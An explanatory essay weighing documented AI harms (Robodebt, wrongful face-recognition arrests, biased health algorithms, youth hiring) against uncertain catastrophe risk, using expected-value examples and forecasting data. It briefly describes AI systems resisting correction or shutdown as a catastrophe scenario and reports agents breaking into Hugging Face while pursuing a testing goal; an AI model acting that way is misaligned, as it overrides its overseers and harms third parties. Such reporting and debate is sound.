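# Documented AI harms and uncertain AI catastrophe: how the strength of evidence should affect priorities

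## The argument from firmer evidence and the case against it

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people, and journalists and researchers have documented many of these harms. Some researchers fear that more capable AI systems could kill a large part of humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. No such catastrophe has happened, and estimates of its probability are matters of judgment. Regulators, funders and researchers have to decide how much effort each problem deserves. Many people think the present harms should come first because the evidence for them is stronger.

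The dispute became prominent in 2023, when hundreds of well-known people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It intensified again in September 2026. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces this to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, then put the probability of human extinction through AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) soon replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI was already causing harms and that a constant focus on the end of the world had made things worse. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*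 quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought the warnings could distract from practical safety work.

### What the terms mean

A documented harm is a recorded injury with AI identified as a contributing cause. At the start of the Iran war, for example, the United States bombed a primary school and killed as many as 180 people, most of them girls. According to the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), the military had relied on AI to identify the school as a target. Because this account comes from a columnist rather than an inquiry, AI's role is less well established than the deaths. Documenting the case also doesn't establish how common such errors are.

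An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills or permanently disempowers a very large number of people, with human extinction as the extreme case. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways it could happen. In the first, AI systems give a small group the expert knowledge to make a pathogen that is deadlier and more contagious than natural ones. In the second, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and resist being corrected or switched off.

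In decision theory, "risk" means that the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as they are in roulette. In Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can name the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, published in the newsletter Big Technology, puts AI extinction in this class by calling the risk "completely unquantifiable", though it adds that ignoring the fears completely would be unwise. Ambiguity is uncertainty about a probability itself, often expressed as a range. A doctor faces ambiguity if she knows only that a new drug harms between one patient in a thousand and one in twenty. Deep uncertainty usually means that experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or even the value of the outcomes, and it describes the debate about AI catastrophe well.

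Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A measure with a 10 per cent chance of saving 50 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of five lives saved.

### The argument from firmer evidence

People rarely set the argument out in full. Reconstructed as premises, it runs as follows:

1. The evidence that AI harms people now is firmer than the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.
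2. Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe have weak grounds.
3. Of two problems, the one with the firmer evidence has the stronger claim on resources.
4. Attention and money are limited, so effort that goes to catastrophe is lost to present harms.
5. Therefore present harms should come first.

The first two premises are about what is known, and many people who worry about catastrophe would accept them. The Los Angeles Times reports that Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, says extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies". He and his colleagues still concede that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out".

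Premise 3 is the contentious one, because it moves from a fact about evidence to a claim about what to do. It can be defended in at least four ways. The first is that a well-studied harm is more tractable, because people understand it better and so can design a remedy and check whether it works. The second is that anyone who asks for money or restrictions because of a threat has the burden of first showing that the threat is real. The third is that a poorly supported estimate should be marked down before anyone acts on it. The fourth appeals to ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones, which many people show and some theorists consider reasonable. A person can accept one of these defences and reject the rest.

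Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, researchers at Google and at universities in Montreal, gave an early version of the argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 reply to that spring's statement on extinction. They wrote that the AI community had documented the present risks well, that these were "existing risks, not hypothetical ones", and that solutions to some of them had already been proposed. They also argued that forecasts become less useful in practice the further ahead they look. They compared the case for prioritising extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of hell makes belief in God rational however unlikely God's existence may be. If an outcome is infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, so the size of the probability makes no difference. They accepted that some research on extinction risk should continue,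 but opposed making that risk a global priority on a level with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

Richards and colleagues also make a different argument, that extinction through a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely" because AI depends on people for its power, chips and maintenance, and because people could intervene at many points during the long transition to a fully automated economy. Someone with good grounds for a very low probability can put it into an expected-value calculation without any special rule about weak evidence. The argument from firmer evidence matters where nobody has good grounds for either a low or a high probability.

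The advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch comes closer to the pure form. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object to "false precision". They say expected-value reasoning works best with probabilities from repeated trials, such as coin tosses, whereas the probabilities in the AI debate are personal judgments gathered by polling experts about unprecedented events. In their view, treating such disasters as calculable diverts attention and resources from concrete harms. They also object that rights and dignity do not fit into a calculation in which extinction can outweigh everything else. This second objection is about values, so it would stand even if the probabilities were known exactly.

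The think tank Brookings argued mainly from urgency in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), saying that policymakers and researchers should "devote the bulk of their time and energy to addressing more urgent AI ...". It based this recommendation on its judgment in July 2025 that progress had slowed and generally intelligent systems were remote, which left "plenty of time" to work on existential risks. That judgment has held up poorly. A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into the AI platform Hugging Face while pursuing a testing goal, as Big Technology recounts. Even in 2025, though, Brookings accepted that developers would eventually have to face these risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee similarly held that apocalyptic concerns are exaggerated and must not distract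 policymakers, but that catastrophe cannot be excluded and early-warning indicators are lacking.

### The opposing argument

Those who would put catastrophe first start from the same ignorance and draw the opposite conclusion from it. Their argument also has five steps:

1. An AI catastrophe would do vastly more damage than the documented harms do.
2. Nobody can at present show that its probability is small enough to ignore.
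3. Where wrongly dismissing a threat would cost far more than guarding against it needlessly, the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss it.
4. Some measures available now would lower the probability.
5. Therefore, where the two problems compete, the unmeasured tail (the extreme and improbable end of the range of outcomes) should govern the choice.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) gives the fullest defence of the second and third steps. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, but the agency's engineers told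 the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten everyone, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

Price anticipates the objection that the shuttle engineers had objective probabilities and AI researchers do not. He thinks the difference is one of degree, since nobody had run large trials on the shuttle either. Risk managers, he adds, routinely use contested figures drawn from expert judgment, because doing nothing is also a choice. He also addresses "Pascal's mugging", the worry that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. He answers that we should consider the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny".

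This last answer is weaker than the rest because it relies on estimates whose basis the other side disputes, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks the numbers are guesswork. The point about dismissal is stronger. If the evidence is too poor to support a probability of 5 per cent, it is also too poor to support one in ten million, and confidently dismissing the risk requires a probability about that low.

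Price does not go as far as the conclusion in step 5. He recommends that one community of researchers deal with both kinds of problem. Taking a threat seriously does not require putting it first, and whether to do so depends on step 4, that is, on how much a measure would lower the threat's probability and what else the same money could do.

### Whether the two concerns compete

Both arguments depend on the assumption that resources for one problem come at the expense of the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of this assumption, that news about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.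 Each treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential threats, its immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

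The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The same rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. One result in the second experiment pointed towards distraction, as participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, that result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051), and in the larger third experiment the rating was a negligible 0.11 higher. Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

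This is good evidence against a simple psychological claim. But the participants saw only a handful of headlines once, and they could rate every danger as highly as they liked instead of dividing a fixed sum among them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise cautions that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

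The public record after the spring of 2023 gives mixed evidence on whether attention to extinction drew institutions away from present harms. The United States government's executive order on AI of October 2023 followed months of publicity about extinction and still covered bias, fraud, privacy and the loss of jobs. A few days later, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and institutes stayed at about the same level after that spring or rose. But at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. This evidence cannot settle the question because interest in AI of every kind was rising, so work on present harms may have grown, but by less than it otherwise would have.

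Swoboda and colleagues find a similar gap in a related complaint, that talk of extinction feeds investment in AI and lets company executives steer regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru makes a version of it in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), where she calls the result "regulatory capture". Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation both for the money and for the fear. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.)

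Evidence about budgets would have to show where the money for catastrophe research came from. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. This shows that the field has a rich supporter, but not that work on algorithmic discrimination lost funding. If the foundation had not been interested in catastrophe, it might have spent the money on something unrelated to AI.

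Competition is easier to see in particular decisions. A legislature can pass only so many laws in a year. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on the open release of AI models, which might help keep a dangerous system under control, could also hamper efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. Other measures serve both goals, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, which they expect everyone to agree on. Premise 4 is therefore doubtful for society as a whole but correct for an official or a funder who has one budget and two proposals.

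### Programme A and Programme B

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes that cost the same. Programme A prevents a documented harm and saves 100 lives for certain. Programme B reduces *p*, the probability of an AI catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, by one part in a thousand. If *p* were 1 per cent, for example, Programme B would reduce it to 0.999 per cent.

The expected number of lives that Programme B saves is the reduction in probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

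*p* × 1/1,000 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 × *p*

Suppose that informed people put *p* anywhere between 0.1 and 5 per cent.

| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | Chance that Programme B prevents it | Expected lives saved by B | Lives saved by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 200,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 100 |

The break-even probability is 1 per cent. Programme A is better in expectation below it, and Programme B is better above it. Even at 5 per cent, Programme B will almost certainly save nobody.

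All these numbers are illustrative. No real programme against present harms saves an exactly known number of lives, and nobody knows how far a given measure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. The example fixes both quantities so that only *p* is uncertain. It uses a death toll of 10 million rather than extinction to avoid a dispute over how to count future generations. The loss from extinction would depend on how much weight they deserve, and with enough of them included, almost any value of *p* would favour Programme B. Richards and colleagues and AlgorithmWatch reject that kind of calculation.

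The expected-value calculation does not depend on where the probability came from. A funder who settles on 2 per cent should choose Programme B, whether the figure comes from a century of records or a poll of researchers. Anyone who would still choose Programme A because its evidence is firmer has to either give a reason to think that *p* is below 1 per cent or defend a rule under which weak evidence counts against Programme B in its own right.

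## How well present AI harms are measured

The argument from firmer evidence starts from the premise that people know present AI harms well. Programme A takes this for granted, since it saves exactly 100 lives. But "documented" can mean several things. A doctor who reports that a patient fell ill after taking a new drug has documented an illness. She has not shown that the drug caused it, how many other patients it affects, or whether they would have done better without it. The same four claims arise with AI:

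- Existence: the injury happened.
- Causation: an AI system contributed to it.
- Frequency: such injuries happen on a known share of the occasions on which they could.
- Net size: people are worse off, by a known amount, than they would have been if humans or simpler tools had done the same work.

The evidence for one of these can be excellent while the evidence for the others is missing.

### Two benefit scandals

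Official inquiries can demand documents and question officials under oath, so they produce some of the best evidence on automated decisions. One examined Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to find overpaid welfare recipients. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the Department of Human Services divided each yearly total by 26 and automatically raised a debt when the result did not match the person's reports. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so they seemed to have hidden income for six months.

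About 526,000 people received Robodebt notices. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) puts the number of wrongful debts at 470,000, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. These are counts of different things, so they do not conflict. Few harms have such good frequency data, which exists here because the government sent every notice and collected every payment itself.

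It is less clear that Robodebt was an AI harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme discussed automated decision making and data matching as features of the scheme, but dividing annual income by 26 involves no learning from data and no prediction. People chose the faulty rule, which would have produced the same errors if applied by hand, and automation let them apply it to half a million others. Robodebt is an AI harm only under a broad definition, and a narrow one excludes the case whose harms have been counted best.

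Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that the Dutch tax authorities used in the childcare benefits affair to score applications by the risk that they were inaccurate. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality. A civil servant then had to review the applications with the highest scores but, according to Amnesty International, got no explanation of the score. A press account in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, reports that debts to the tax agency pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty and that the authorities took more than a thousand children into foster care.

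It is hard to say how much of this was due to the model. A parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms had played a key part, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). But the model only selected cases, and officials decided them. BTW Media adds that the authorities used nationality in several separate processes, and that a later inquiry described the affair as part of a long history of hardening fraud policy and failures by ministers, parliament and the courts. Counting the families the model harmed would require knowing which ones officials would have pursued without it, and those officials were already using nationality to select people. So there is no count of the injuries that machine learning caused in this scandal, and the other scandal, which has a good count, involved hardly any AI.

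### An algorithm that researchers could examine

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) came much closer to isolating the software's effect. American hospitals used the algorithm to pick patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. It predicted each patient's future costs, which the hospitals used as a stand-in for medical need. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores than their health warranted.

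The researchers had the scores, the data behind them and the patients' medical records at a large hospital, so they could show directly that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result.

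This is about as good as causal evidence on AI harm gets, because the researchers could see inside the process. But they measured who missed out on a programme, not how many people became sicker or died as a result. Their main comparison was also with a less biased algorithm, so it doesn't show how fairly the hospitals would have chosen patients without any algorithm.

### Face recognition errors and wrongful arrests

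Researchers have measured the errors of face recognition software far better than the harms that follow from them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial systems on large collections of photographs. A system scores how similar two faces are and declares a match if the score passes a cutoff. A match between two different people is a false positive, which can send police to an innocent person's home. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports false positive rates by age, sex and region of birth, using good frontal portraits.

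The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the top-performing system as of March 2025 made false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, at rates of about one in 50 and one in 15,000. Ratios this extreme are partly noise, because the narrowest groups have the fewest photographs. Averaged over the ten best systems, the rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. Differences between countries in cameras, or in how many photographs carry the wrong name, may account for some of this. The chief scientist of a face recognition company told the Federation's researchers that in practice he sees a ratio between racial groups of only about 1.5, though his employer has an interest in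 a low number.

These rates have a proper denominator, but they count errors in tests rather than harm to people. Police also work with much worse pictures. The system that was best at matching mugshots missed about one in 500 correct matches in that test, but one in 30 when the test compared photographs from a kiosk with a gallery of visa pictures. Stills from shop security cameras are even harder to match, and there are no large labelled collections of them for measuring the errors.

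The number of known victims looks tiny by comparison. In January 2025, *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US*, an entry in the AI incidents monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), put the American total at eight or more. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine by March 2026. At about the same time, Yu and Wessler named fourteen people in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against police use of the technology.

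Eleven of the fourteen arrests in that list had already happened by January 2025, when only eight were known. One of the eleven was the 2021 arrest of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. According to Yu and Wessler, police hid their use of face recognition from the court that issued the warrant, and her case became public only about five years later. AI Incident Database's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Software Causes Wrongful Arrests Without Defendant Knowledge* records that some defendants did not know the software had played any part in their arrest, and some victims may never find out.

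The New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in the first five years they used it. Dividing the fourteen errors by a number like that would not give even a rough error rate, because they are only the ones that came to light, and they come from the whole country over more than six years.

The software was a cause in each case, but never the only one. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025, although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man they were looking for. Before at least seven of the arrests, witnesses picked the software's match from a line-up because that person resembled the suspect more than the others did. Witnesses also pick the wrong person when no software is involved.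 Each individual injustice is beyond dispute, but the net size of the harm is unknown because none of these counts compares wrongful arrests per investigation with and without the software.

### Young workers

For jobs, by contrast, there are statistics on millions of workers but hardly any identifiable victims. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, then tracks employment by age group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations has fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the other three fifths has grown by about 10 per cent. Employment of these young workers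 in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample has grown.

The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and dismissals have not risen. Individual cases are therefore almost impossible to find, because nobody can name the applicant who would otherwise have been hired. Evidence of causation has to come from statistics instead, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that theirs are descriptive.

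When they account for how many graduates each occupation employs, their estimate for the most exposed fifth drops from 18 to 9 per cent. One possible explanation is that something else has hurt educated young people, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. Another is that AI harms them by replacing what they learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. Of the roughly 30 percentage points these occupations have since lost relative to the least exposed ones, about 13 reversed the boom and about 17 took them below their earlier position.

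The gap also may not be as large outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, ADP's payroll data show a gap of 13 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths. The American Community Survey, a large official household survey, shows a gap of about 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly on education, health and public administration, where a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey has made totals harder to compare.

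The main rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the jobs that people can do from home. Their measures of the two have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Beginners are harder to supervise remotely and learn more slowly that way, so remote work gives firms a separate reason to prefer experienced people. Researchers who measure only AI exposure may mistake the effects of remote work for those of AI.

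Lambert and Schindler compared AI and remote work as explanations for the fall in junior hiring, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. They found a similar fall in junior hiring at firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022, which strengthens the case that remote work matters. They do not claim to have ruled out large effects of AI, and their data stop in 2025.

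Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found slower employment growth for young people in exposed occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler infer who is junior from the positions in online CVs, whereas the payroll records give people's ages.

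OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the economist David Deming leans towards remote work as the explanation, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. That timing is a good reason to think something other than AI started the decline, but a weaker reason to think AI has had no part in the widening of the gap since then, which continued into the middle of 2026.

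Several other analyses cast doubt on AI as the cause. OPB also reports that economists at the New York Fed found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young workers, and according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found no consistent negative effects in occupations with AI exposure. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be the driver because unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the same split between exposed and unexposed jobs among occupations that need no degree, which weakens that inference. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes the European Central Bank as saying that the evidence does not yet allow anyone to attribute the pattern specifically to generative AI or to remote work, which seems right.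 Even if AI were proven to affect hiring, the net effect would still depend on what work the young people found instead and on any jobs that AI created elsewhere.

### Chatbots, elections and sexual images

Lawsuits have drawn attention to deaths that families blame on chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI denies responsibility. A court in such a case can read every message between the user and the chatbot, which is far more detail than most suicide investigations get, but it cannot observe what the user would have done without the chatbot.

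Population figures do not show how chatbots affect users' mental health. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Many people in any population of that size think about suicide, so the figure mainly measures how many people in distress use ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have made some of them worse and others better. Case reports of users who developed delusions have the same limitation, because early psychosis may itself lead a person to talk to a chatbot for hours. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without heavy chatbot use.

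Investigators of election disinformation often have the fake itself but no measure of its effect. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The authorities traced the calls to a political consultant, so both the deception and AI's part in it are certain, but nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the calls. The effect of the fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering, which Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) mentions as a notable incident, is also unknown.

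Harm from AI-generated sexual images of real people is easier to attribute to AI, because the image is itself the injury and AI made it. Its frequency is harder to measure. In a survey that the child-protection organisation Thorn published in 2025, about one in 17 American teenagers said they had been the target of such an image, but some teenagers may not know about an image or may be unwilling to tell a researcher. Reports from technology companies are a worse guide. The main American clearing house for reports of child abuse material received more than a million reports related to AI in 2025, but according to Bloomberg the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data gathered for training AI models. That discovery was serious, but it is almost no help in estimating how many fake images people are making.

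On the four claims, the cases compare as follows.

| Case | Existence | Causation by AI | Frequency | Net size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Certain | Automation certain, AI only on a broad definition | Well counted | Money well measured, distress not |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Certain | Shared with officials and policy | Victims roughly counted, the model's share unknown | Unknown |
| Health-care algorithm | Certain | Firm | Firm for the patients studied | Lost places measured, lost health not |
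| Wrongful arrests | Certain | Shared with police | Unknown | Unknown |
| Young workers' jobs | Firm in payroll data, weaker nationally | Disputed | Estimated for groups | Unknown |
| Chatbots and suicide or delusion | Certain for the deaths and illnesses | Alleged, hard to prove | Unknown | Unknown |
| Election disinformation | Certain for the fakes | Certain for the fakes, unknown for votes | Unknown | Unknown |
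| AI-generated sexual images | Certain | Certain | Rough surveys | Severe in known cases, total unknown |

### Why incident counts are not rates

General statements about how fast AI harms are growing usually rest on incident databases. The AI Incident Database is crowd-sourced. According to TIME, its editors collect news coverage and merge reports about the same event into one entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the more than 750 incidents it held by 2024. The OECD's monitor draws daily on mainstream media around the world, according to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), and an AI system writes the summaries.

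Entries in either database can cover different amounts of harm, so it is hard to say what their total measures. The OECD monitor's entry *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026) combines two separate events that involved different kinds of software. In one, a camera system mistook a Baltimore student for a gunman. In the other, police jailed a Tennessee grandmother for months after a false face match. In the AI Incident Database, one entry covers many wrongful arrests that the *Washington Post* uncovered across the country, while another may cover a single fake video.

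The databases also depend on what journalists choose to cover, and journalists look for stories that are new and have a victim willing to talk. A job applicant whom software rejected unfairly will probably never know it, so reporters have nobody to interview. When the public becomes more interested in AI, newspapers print more about its failures. TIME reports that recorded incidents rose by 50 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024, but it attributes part of the rise to increased media attention. Totals for past years also change because database editors keep adding older cases.

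The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) deals with the growth in coverage by sorting reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of the total. These shares help show where attention is moving. But if reports of deepfakes triple, the share of privacy cases falls even when the number of privacy violations hasn't changed.

A more serious problem is that counts of reported harms usually lack a denominator, such as the number of times AI systems were used. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, explains that when reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or companies may have deployed twice as many systems. The count alone isn't enough to tell which. Self-driving cars are the exception, because American regulators require crash reports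 and can compare them with the miles driven. For hiring, Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

In medicine, there is not even an agreed denominator for the rate of AI-related injuries. Suppose a hospital records 20 injuries in a year in which its AI tools produced 50,000 outputs, doctors acted on 2,000 of them, and 1,000 patients had an AI system involved in their care. The injuries amount to 0.04 per cent of outputs, 1 per cent of decisions or 2 per cent of patients. Santoro emphasises that one could not tell from any of these rates whether AI caused the injuries, because some of the patients would have been harmed even if their doctors had not used AI.

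The databases are still useful, although they cannot be used to rank harms by size. One well-sourced entry is enough to establish that a kind of failure can happen, and a regulator who learns of it can look for other cases.

### What remains of the premise

Premise 1 of the argument from firmer evidence holds for the existence of present harms. We know without a forecast or a model that police have jailed innocent people after false face matches. But a funder choosing between programmes also needs to know how large a harm is and how much of it AI causes, and the evidence on those points is good in only a few cases. The best evidence comes from places where an inquiry or a research team obtained complete internal records, so which harms are well measured depends more on access to records than on severity.

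Some counts overstate AI harm because they include ordinary automation, as with Robodebt, or may include effects of remote work rather than AI. Others are far too low. The OECD calls the incidents that reach the media "only the tip of the iceberg". Nobody has measured how many go unreported, but the wrongful arrests that took years to surface suggest that some do. A small documented total is therefore weak evidence that the harm is small, particularly where victims cannot see the software that affected them.

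In the running example, such errors would change the break-even probability. If the harm were smaller than it seemed and Programme A saved only 20 lives, Programme B would be better in expectation whenever the probability of catastrophe exceeded 0.2 per cent. If under-reporting had hidden most of the harm and Programme A saved 300 lives, Programme B would be better only if that probability exceeded 3 per cent.

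## What estimates of AI catastrophe rest on

Whether *p*, the probability of an AI catastrophe, exceeds the break-even point is a matter of judgment. Most published judgments come from surveys of AI researchers or from exercises run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers. The rest were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting short-term events, mostly political and economic ones. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers over four stages. They could win prizes for good written reasons.

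Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be scored. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. The method assumes that the best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to think hard about the question. Among both superforecasters and experts, the best scorers gave lower estimates of extinction. Superforecasters also outscored the experts, but only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group whose members have talked a lot about forecasts.

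The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent probability that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Only 29 AI experts answered the question, compared with 88 superforecasters. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay against using such figures in government, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that opinions varied even more within the groups than between them. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 12 per cent or more. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or more, and a quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on the institute's chart.

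In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers report that few participants changed their minds over months of argument, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is easier to explain if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, knowing that no result would embarrass them soon, than if they were patiently weighing clues about the distant future. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, which supports the idea that participants were defending existing beliefs.

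Part of the disagreement was about timing. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. On the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3 and 7 per cent. The experts' median was then a little over twice the superforecasters', compared with about nine times for extinction by 2100 without the assumption. Only about twenty experts answered, and the follow-up questions defined extinction less precisely, so the exact ratios don't mean much.

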